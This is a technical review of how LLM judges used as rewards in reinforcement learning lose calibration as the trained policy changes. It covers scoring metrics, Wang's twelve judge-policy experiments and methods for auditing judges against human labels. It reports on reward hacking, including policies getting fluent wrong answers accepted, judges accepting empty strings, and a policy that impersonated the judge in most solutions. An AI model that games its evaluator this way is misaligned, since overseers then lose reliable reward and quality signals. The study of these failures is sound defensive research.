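# Detecting and correcting drift in LLM judge calibration during reinforcement learning training

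## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and what calibration means

Developers finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update to the model's weights makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, the scoring procedure can be an exact check, such as comparing the answer with a known result or running unit tests. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and people cannot grade every answer by hand. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or more than five million answers in total.

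Developers use a second model to score the answers of the model being trained, and compare its scores with human labels on a small sample. That sample usually contains answers written before training, but the scorer is used on answers written during training. If the relation between a fixed scorer's scores and human judgement changes because the model being trained has changed, the scorer's calibration has drifted.

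### The policy and its judge

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, and each action is a whole answer. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over the answers it might write, and every training step changes that distribution.

A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers. The simplest kind is only prompted with a question. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave a judge a grade-school maths problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct result, and asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The reward came from the difference between the judge's internal scores for those two words, so it could fall anywhere between a firm no and a firm yes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*,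 asked for a whole number from 0 to 9 and used the expected score, which is the sum of each number multiplied by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge split evenly between 6 and 7 then yields 6.5.

A *reward model* is a judge trained specifically to score answers. It is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or another model have labeled the better one. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier models compare each pair four times, then dropped the pairs with no clear winner, leaving 66,000 pairs.

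To get from pairs to single scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests that also serves for ranking sports teams. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

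Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss and points out that it depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The loss therefore carries no information on whether an answer is good in absolute terms, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A score of 2 can mean different things on different prompts. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) put a strong open reward model's scores through the sigmoid and read them as probabilities of correctness. The result was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

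### One training step

Most of the experiments below update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (8 in Wang's runs, 16 in DeepSeek-R1, 64 in DeepSeekMath), and the judge scores each one. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean score. GRPO raises the probability of every word in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

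Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The original method also divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 0.32 here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping this division because it gives extra weight to prompts whose answers get similar scores. Both versions use a clipping rule that limits how much a single update can gain by changing a word's probability.

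No human judgement enters this loop. If the answer that scored 0.9 is wrong in a way the judge misses, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a correct answer. The subtraction also removes any constant that the judge adds to all answers on a prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score doesn't matter at this stage. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

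### Calibration and ranking

A judge is *calibrated* if its scores work as probabilities: among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are good. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the general condition for classifiers. Carried over to a judge, it reads

P(answer is good | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this at every value of p with finitely many labels, so the usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), groups the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its fraction of good answers, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean of (label − score)², where the label is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The human label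 minus the judge score is called the *residual*.

Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by *AUC* (some papers write AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

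Ten invented answers show how much these measures can differ. Four of the answers are good. Judge A gives all ten high scores, and judge B gives each one 0.40. The last column is for the repair described later.

| Answer | Human label | Judge A | Judge B | Judge A after a Platt map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | good | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 3 | good | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
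| 4 | good | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 5 | bad | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 6 | bad | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 7 | bad | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 8 | bad | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 9 | bad | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 10 | bad | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **ECE** | | 0.51 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| **AUC** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Judge A scores every good answer above every bad one, so its AUC is 1, but its scores are very inaccurate as probabilities. The four answers scored above 0.9 average 0.95 and all are good, so the gap between the average score and the fraction that are good is 0.05. The four between 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.85 and none is good, so the gap is 0.85. The last two average 0.75 and neither is good, so the gap is 0.75. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.51.

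Judge B has an ECE of zero because 40% of the answers are good and it scores every answer 0.40. It is useless as a reward, since every advantage would be zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor make the same point about constant guesses, so they report ECE but choose between judges using the Brier score and log-loss, a similar measure. Both depend on how informative the scores are as well as how well calibrated they are. The Brier score can still be misleading, since B's is better than A's here even though A would be the better judge to train a policy on.

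AUC pools answers from all prompts, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge can only distinguish easy problems from hard ones. It gives 0.9 to all ten answers on an easy problem, nine of them correct, and 0.2 to all ten on a hard problem, two of them correct. Its calibration is perfect and its AUC is 0.85, but GRPO gets no signal because the scores within each group are identical. Conversely, a Bradley-Terry reward model can order the answers to every prompt correctly, while offsets between prompts lower its AUC.

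Real judges show a milder form of the gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition maths with a judge of about 27 billion parameters, and logged whether each answer was actually correct. Over all 25,600 answers in the run, the judge's AUC was 0.956. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time. This is useful, since chance would give 12.5%, but much less impressive than the AUC.

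Calibration matters for training even though the update uses only differences within a group, partly because the size of those differences counts. In the version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used, a lead of 0.6 pushes the policy twice as hard as a lead of 0.3. Calibration also makes the training curve a measure of quality, because a calibrated judge's mean score equals the fraction of good answers. Without calibration, mean reward could rise because the answers are better or because the judge overrates them, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

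### The Platt fit

Where a judge ranks well and its numbers are off, a small correction can help. The most common one is the *Platt fit*:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit, which is the inverse of the sigmoid, maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Multiplying by *a* then spreads the scores out or pulls them together, adding *b* shifts them all by the same amount, and the sigmoid turns the result back into a probability. A developer chooses *a* and *b* to maximize the likelihood of a set of human labels, without changing the judge. This two-parameter function is called a *calibration map*. If *a* is positive, the map preserves the order of the answers, so AUC doesn't change.

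In the table, a = 5 and b = −11 reduce judge A's ECE from 0.51 to 0.08. These values are hand-picked because, with ten labels and a perfect split between good and bad answers, a maximum-likelihood fit would increase a without limit. Real fits use more labels, and the good and bad answers overlap. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labelled answers and found a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a raw score of 0.80 into 0.71. For an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, the same labels gave a = 0.718 and b = −0.799, which turns 0.80 into 0.55. Wang fitted the same kind of map to answers from the policies before reinforcement learning began. Both papers held a and b fixed for the whole run.

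### Why the judge stays frozen

One reason to hold the judge fixed is that refitting a map or retraining a reward model takes new labels, and retraining also takes computing time. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because policies learn to exploit them and partly because retraining them would need substantial computing resources and complicate the pipeline. A fixed judge also keeps a run interpretable, because rewards from before and after a change in the judge can't be compared. Schemes that update the scorer tend to do so in blocks. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for chemistry models in which a second model supplies the reward, freezes that second model for a full pass over the data and swaps it only between passes. Iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) repeats rounds of collecting new preference labels, retraining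 the reward model and training the policy.

Meanwhile the policy moves. The standard measure of how far is the *KL divergence* from the starting policy π₀ to the current policy π:

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π.

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. At 0 nats the two distributions are identical. At 5 nats an answer from the current policy is, by geometric mean, about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy. Many recipes penalize this quantity. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also guards against overoptimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight at 0.04 and DeepSeek-AI at 0.001, while Wang used no penalty. DeepSeek-AI also replaced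 the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty restrained only the movement since the last replacement.

The probability in the definition of calibration refers to some population of answers, so a claim that a judge is calibrated is incomplete unless it names that population. Guo and colleagues state that the correction methods they compare assume the fitting data and later data come from the same distribution, but reinforcement learning is meant to change the distribution. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), accordingly treats the mismatch between a fixed evaluator and a policy under optimisation as predictable.

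Agnihotri and Kapoor's results show how much the population matters. On their full training set, the frozen map gave scores slightly below the true accuracy. When they trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the same map gave a mean reward of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17, although the AUC was still 0.89. The choice of problems explains much of that error, since about five in six answers there were wrong, while the labels behind the map covered problems of mixed difficulty. Drift in the strict sense can occur even when the prompts and the judge stay the same and only the policy's way of answering changes. A calibration check made before the first step may therefore no longer hold a hundred or a thousand steps later.

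## Why calibration fails as the policy changes

Bayes' rule shows how a judge's calibration depends on the answers the policy writes. Let g be the share of good answers in the policy's current output, f₁(s) the frequency of score s among the good answers, and f₀(s) its frequency among the bad ones. Then

P(good | s) = g·f₁(s) / [g·f₁(s) + (1 − g)·f₀(s)],

or, written as odds,

P(good | s) / P(bad | s) = [g / (1 − g)] × [f₁(s) / f₀(s)].

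A calibration map estimates the left-hand side. Every term on the right depends on the policy. Freezing the judge keeps the score of each text constant, but g, f₁ and f₀ can still change.

Calibration can fail during training even though people's opinion of a given answer and the judge's score for it both stay the same. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that some inputs become more common and others rarer while the chance of each label given the full input stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that the chance of a label given only a summary of the input can still change, even if no previously impossible inputs appear. The summary prevents this for every such shift only if it retains everything in the input that bears on the label, which a single score rarely does.

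Suppose a judge gives 0.80 both to full derivations, 90% of which are correct, and to short, confident answers, 40% of which are correct. If the starting policy writes four derivations for every short answer, the share of correct answers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the judge is calibrated for this policy at that score. If training raises the short answers to 70% of the total, the share of correct answers falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

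### What happens to the ranking

In the mildest case, only g, the share of good answers, changes. Suppose a judge is calibrated when half the answers are good, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If only 20% are good, because the prompts are harder or the policy is worse, the factor g/(1 − g) drops from 1 to 0.25 and the same score means even odds. Successful training causes the opposite error: if 80% are good, a score of 0.8 means odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The odds for every score change by the same factor, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. AUC also stays the same, because it compares good answers with bad ones and doesn't depend on the share of each. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that true- and false-positive rates don't change in this case either, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction, which is to apply Bayes' rule with the new share.

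Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard-problem run looks largely like this. About 36% of the labelled answers used to fit their calibration map were correct, compared with 17% of the answers in that run. If nothing else had changed, the odds that an answer was correct should therefore have been lower by a factor of 2.7 at every score.

The judge's score distributions for good and bad answers, f₁ and f₀, can also shift. If the policy adopts a more confident tone and the judge raises the scores of good and bad answers equally on the logit scale, the ranking stays the same and a new constant in the Platt fit corrects the scores. If the scores of bad answers rise more than those of good ones, the two distributions overlap more and the ranking gets worse. An increasing calibration map can't fix the ranking because it preserves the order of the scores.

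Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge lost nearly all its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered grade-school maths problems with its reasoning suppressed, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Its pass rate under the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. In the run with the full breakdown, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, so an acceptance multiplied the odds of correctness by 1.5 at first and by only 1.07 later. When the judge was held at its starting weights and tested on a smaller set of problems, its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%, because the answers had changed.

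### Selection for overrated answers

Reinforcement learning pushes f₀ upward at high scores because it selects answers using the judge's score, including its errors. Random changes in the policy's style would sometimes raise f₀ there and sometimes lower it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) splits the true objective into what this report calls the average judge score and the average residual, both under the current policy. Training raises only the average score, which can increase because the answers are better or because their residuals are more negative.

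Selecting for high scores would leave P(good | s) unchanged if the judge were calibrated separately on every prompt and training made high-scoring answers more common without changing the mix of answers at each score. Real judges are not calibrated on every prompt. When all the policy's answers to a problem are wrong, the highest-scoring answer in the group is the most overrated, and GRPO reinforces it. A map calibrated on average over easy and hard problems does not prevent this.

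Zhou isolated this effect in an experiment without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then acted as the judge that chose among them. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate on hidden unit tests by 0.20 with one candidate per problem and by 0.59 with 16. The true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

The top of the score scale is also where the judge has been checked least. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covers. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers doesn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why for reward models. If a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which answers it is trained on, so even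 with unlimited data, the best fit for the old policy's answers is generally not the best fit for the new policy's.

### Twelve judge-policy pairs

Wang's experiment, published in October 2026, tracks these changes step by step with frozen judges. Wang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Wang then trained these policies with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step. The judges came from four model families and saw no reference answer. For each pair of policy and judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold on the score from the step-0 Platt map so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

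The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that score at or above this threshold. Wang also reports a *fooled fraction*, the rise in that rate divided by the largest rise possible. Onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 and stays at or above that level for two consecutive five-step windows.

| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC, step 0 | False-positive rate, step 0 | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Onset (step) | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
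|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.54 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.359 | 0.78 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 19 | 0.83 |
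| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.547 | 0.99 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.539 | 0.91 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.555 | 0.98 | 17 | 0.97 |

The false-positive rate rose in every policy-judge pair. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems, measured with the policy always choosing its most likely next word, rose by at most 0.04 when averaged over each pair's runs. It fell sharply under the weakest judges. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 0.33 to 0.09 with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge and to 0.02 with the OLMo-2-1B judge.

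Some of this could be due to the training recipe, so Wang repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), which suggests that the judge had held it back. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. The recipe may have been too short or too weak to teach that policy much with any reward.

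Accuracy on the training samples rose early in training in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four of these pairs that Wang checked, most of the rise came from less random sampling, though it could easily be mistaken for progress. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, for instance, the smaller policy's accuracy at step 50 had risen by 0.13 under random sampling but by only 0.004 when it chose its most likely words.

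The labels also contain a small error. When the usual marker was missing, Wang's automatic parser took the last number in an answer as the result, and 17 of 300 accepted answers labeled wrong were actually right. Most of these came from the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, where a corrected parser lowers the fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37.

### One pair in numbers

With the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, an acceptance became weaker evidence that an answer was correct as training progressed. Between step 0 and step 150, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the answers' accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86.

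At the start, the judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 26.5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were correct was therefore about

0.33 × 0.80 / (0.33 × 0.80 + 0.67 × 0.265) ≈ 0.60.

The later acceptance rate for correct answers isn't known, but it can't exceed 1, which gives an upper limit of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.28.

The judge's acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that it was correct by 3.0 at the start of training and by at most 1.16 later. The policy's lower accuracy explains only a small part of the fall in the share of accepted answers that were correct. If the judge had kept its original true- and false-positive rates, half of the answers it accepted would still have been correct at a policy accuracy of 0.25.

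These calculations are illustrative because the figures come from different samples. The accuracies are for greedily decoded answers to held-out problems, while the false-positive rates are for randomly sampled answers to training problems, and the later rate is an average over steps 101 to 150. The held-out answers alone give similar limits. At most 0.33/0.57 = 0.58 of the accepted answers were correct at the start, and at most 0.25/0.91 = 0.27 were correct at step 150.

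### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang designed the experiment to test whether how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge depends mostly on the judge's quality or on the gap in capability between judge and policy. The second explanation comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths against a frozen, smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 66% on these problems and soon passed it. Reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with true correctness, and eventually accuracy fell too. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. This result fits either explanation,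 because a weaker judge is both worse in itself and further behind the policy.

Wang measured the gap between judge and policy as logit(judge AUC) minus logit(policy accuracy), so a larger value means a judge further ahead. In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger gap was fooled sooner, although it should have lasted at least as long if the gap determined how quickly judges are fooled. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy (a gap of 2.40) than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy (1.49), yet its fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner, at around step 26 rather than step 90.

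Over all 12 pairs, the fooled fraction late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC at step 0 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that started with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero, so AUC is not clearly the better predictor. For onset, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. All these intervals are too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies.

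Wang's study is therefore evidence against the gap being the main cause when the judge is at least as strong as the policy, but it leaves the statistical question open. It provides little evidence about clearly weaker judges, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved nearly as many problems as the policy (58.5% versus 61%). It also came from a different model family and used a different chat template.

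### Why the exploits were ordinary wrong answers

Wang and an AI agent read 20 accepted wrong answers from each of 11 pairs and found fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. Of the 220 answers, 127 used a wrong method or left out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. One answer, for example, correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang's policies did not end up producing the empty responses that some language-model judges accept as correct solutions, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

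This is probably because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's *exposure* as the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the paper's 1.5B policy fell into any of 14 families of odd strings. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, a training step of 256 answers would have contained fewer than 0.03 of them on average. By contrast, in Wang's pair with the 3B judge, about 76% of the 64 answers per step were wrong early on, and the judge accepted 26.5% of the wrong ones, or about 13 per step.

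Judges without a reference are also poor at catching mistakes in fluent answers. Zhou found that a judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given. The judge could solve the problems, but seeing a plausible answer first misled it.

Under other conditions, odd strings can earn high scores from the judge. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' study saw the reference answer, so they caught most ordinary mistakes. When the researchers planted the strings in the policy's fine-tuning data to make them common enough for the policy to learn them, 12 of 21 runs on hard problems ended in exploitation. Kenton and colleagues' policy, which is far more capable than Wang's, learned a different exploit. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge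 or another participant.

### Why a test before training missed it

An accuracy test before training averages over the starting policy's answers. It gives little weight to rare answers that training may make common, and it doesn't show how easily the policy can move towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. In Wang's table, the Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B judges look almost the same for the 0.5B policy at step 0, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.84 and false-positive rates of 0.27 to 0.28. Late in training, their false-positive rates were 0.86, 0.76 and 0.89. AUC gave some indication of the judges' order, but a developer could not have predicted a false-positive rate of 0.86 from the initial 0.27.

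Wang also tested eight candidates for a better predictor. One of them, the slope relating correctness to the judge's raw score, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the eventual fooled fraction in the first eight pairs. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and tested it blind on three new judges, but it predicted no better than AUC.

Lyu and colleagues found that static accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit, with an AUC of 0.379 compared with 0.5 for chance. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its hard-problem runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974 and correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in 6.

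Exposure has to be measured on a particular policy, so it also goes out of date as the policy changes. In four runs with two planted patterns, the policy first exploited the pattern it wrote more often, although the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. In three of the runs, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, despite having low exposure before training. Once the first pattern appeared in most responses in each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still become more common.

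## Auditing the judge against human labels on current outputs

A test of the judge goes out of date as the policy changes, so the developer has to repeat it on current answers to know whether the judge still works. In an audit, the developer has a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during the run) answer a new sample of prompts, then scores the answers with the frozen judge. People label some of the answers good or bad. The residuals, human label minus judge score, show how far off the judge is for this policy.

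A cheaper alternative is to measure the judge's true- and false-positive rates once and use them to correct every later acceptance rate. The standard formula is

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The formula fails when those rates change, as they did in Wang's experiment. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, the judge would accept 86% of a late batch of entirely wrong answers, and the original rates would then give an estimated accuracy of (0.86 − 0.265) / (0.80 − 0.265), or 111%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested the same correction on partly simulated data from four agents, with one judge that made different errors on each agent's outputs. The bias in the estimated success rate reached 0.245 for one agent, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250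 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of each agent's outputs kept the bias below 0.003.

### Drawing the sample

The audit should use the same prompts and sampling settings as training, because it concerns the answers that training rewards. Raters should not know the judge's score, which could bias their verdict towards it, or the training step, which could make them expect better or worse answers. Mixing answers from several checkpoints into one batch hides the step. If a rater becomes stricter during the week, mixing also ensures that the change affects all checkpoints alike.

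High-scoring answers deserve a disproportionate share of the labels, because GRPO reinforces them most and overrated answers are concentrated among them. Suppose a checkpoint writes 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them score above 0.9, and the developer has budget for 300 labels. The developer labels 150 answers from the top tenth and 150 from the rest, and finds mean residuals of −0.30 and −0.05. The plain average of the 300 residuals, −0.175, is too negative because half the sample comes from the top tenth. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 answers gives 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.075.

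Oversampling makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40 in both groups, the standard error of the overall mean is 0.030, compared with 0.023 for 300 labels spread evenly. In the top tenth, however, the standard error falls from 0.073 to 0.033.

More generally, the developer weights each label by the inverse of the probability that its answer was selected. Ameur and colleagues prove that a residual-corrected estimate with these weights is unbiased even if the judge is badly wrong, as long as answers are selected at random with known, nonzero probabilities. To estimate the overall mean most precisely, they label more answers where the judge's score predicts the human label least well. In their simulations, uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal version of that rule, so the better reason to depart from uniform sampling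 is to label more of the top-scoring answers.

### Anchors for raters and judge

Residuals can also change because the raters or the judge changed. To tell these cases apart, the developer adds a fixed *anchor set* to every audit. This set contains answers that people labelled and the judge scored before training began.

| Human labels on anchors | Judge scores on anchors | Residuals on new answers | Likely cause |
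|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | changed | policy drift |
| changed | same | changed | raters' standards |
| same | changed | changed | judge version |

A judge run from stored weights stays the same, but a provider can replace one accessed through an API. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can then change even though the answers haven't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different rationale for each. If such a judge supplied the reward, most GRPO groups would have no training signal.

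Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new version of the judge goes into use. The results show whether the scale has shifted or the order of the answers has changed. A new calibration map can fix only a shift in scale.

Anchors are less reliable for measuring the size of a change. The new Gemma version looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially built anchors but by only 0.11 on a broader pool, where the interval included zero. A developer therefore shouldn't simply subtract the shift on the anchors from the residuals on new answers. Old anchors also can't reveal problems that appear only in new answers, such as a trained policy learning to fool the raters as well as the judge.

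### What each statistic misses

The mean residual is the easiest statistic to read, but opposite errors cancel out. A judge that overrates the top half of the answers by 0.2 and underrates the bottom half by 0.2 has a mean residual of zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) suggests a stronger check, which is to order the answers by score and compute the mean residual for each tenth.

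ECE catches this kind of cancellation, but it is biased upwards in small samples. With 290 labels spread evenly over ten bins, random variation alone gives a perfectly calibrated judge an ECE of about 0.06. An audit should compare its ECE with that figure instead of with zero.

Papers also compute ECE in different ways. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) bins pairwise verdicts by confidence in the predicted winner, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 share a bin. This suits comparisons in which the order of the two answers is random, but it can hide overrating when the judge scores single answers. Suppose half the answers score 0.9 and 80% of those are good, while the other half score 0.1 and none are good. The judge overrates both groups by 0.1, but this version of ECE is zero because all the answers share a bin in which average confidence and accuracy are both 0.9.

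Cohen's kappa measures how much the judge's yes-or-no verdicts agree with human labels beyond chance. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often the two would match if each guessed at random with its own yes rate. Kappa depends on the share of good answers. A judge with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 agrees with people 80% of the time whatever that share is, but its kappa is 0.60 when half the answers are good and 0.35 when 90% are. Kappa can therefore fall because the policy has improved, even if the judge hasn't drifted.

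People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the audit counts how often the judge scores that answer higher. This pair accuracy is the measure closest to what GRPO uses. Random pairs can overstate the judge's accuracy because many contain an obviously bad answer, so some pairs should include the answer the judge scored highest in its group. Pair accuracy doesn't detect overrating that raises both scores equally.

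A judge may also agree closely with human labels because it relies on surface form. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rules based only on surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in one of them. The researchers recommend testing judges with small edits as well, to check that a verdict changes when an edit changes the quality being judged and stays the same when it doesn't.

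### Comparing the judge with other people

Because people disagree with one another, judge-human agreement should be compared with agreement between humans. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report human-human agreement in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with GRPO as simulated chatbots that could earn reward by encouraging a user's harmful plans or echoing a user's politics. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how harmful the responses were. The three authors then rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score.

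The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It held out each of the three authors in turn and compared both that author's labels and the judge's with the average of the other two authors' labels. Alpha was 0.807 for the held-out authors and 0.786 for the judge, and the rank correlations were 0.822 and 0.831, respectively.

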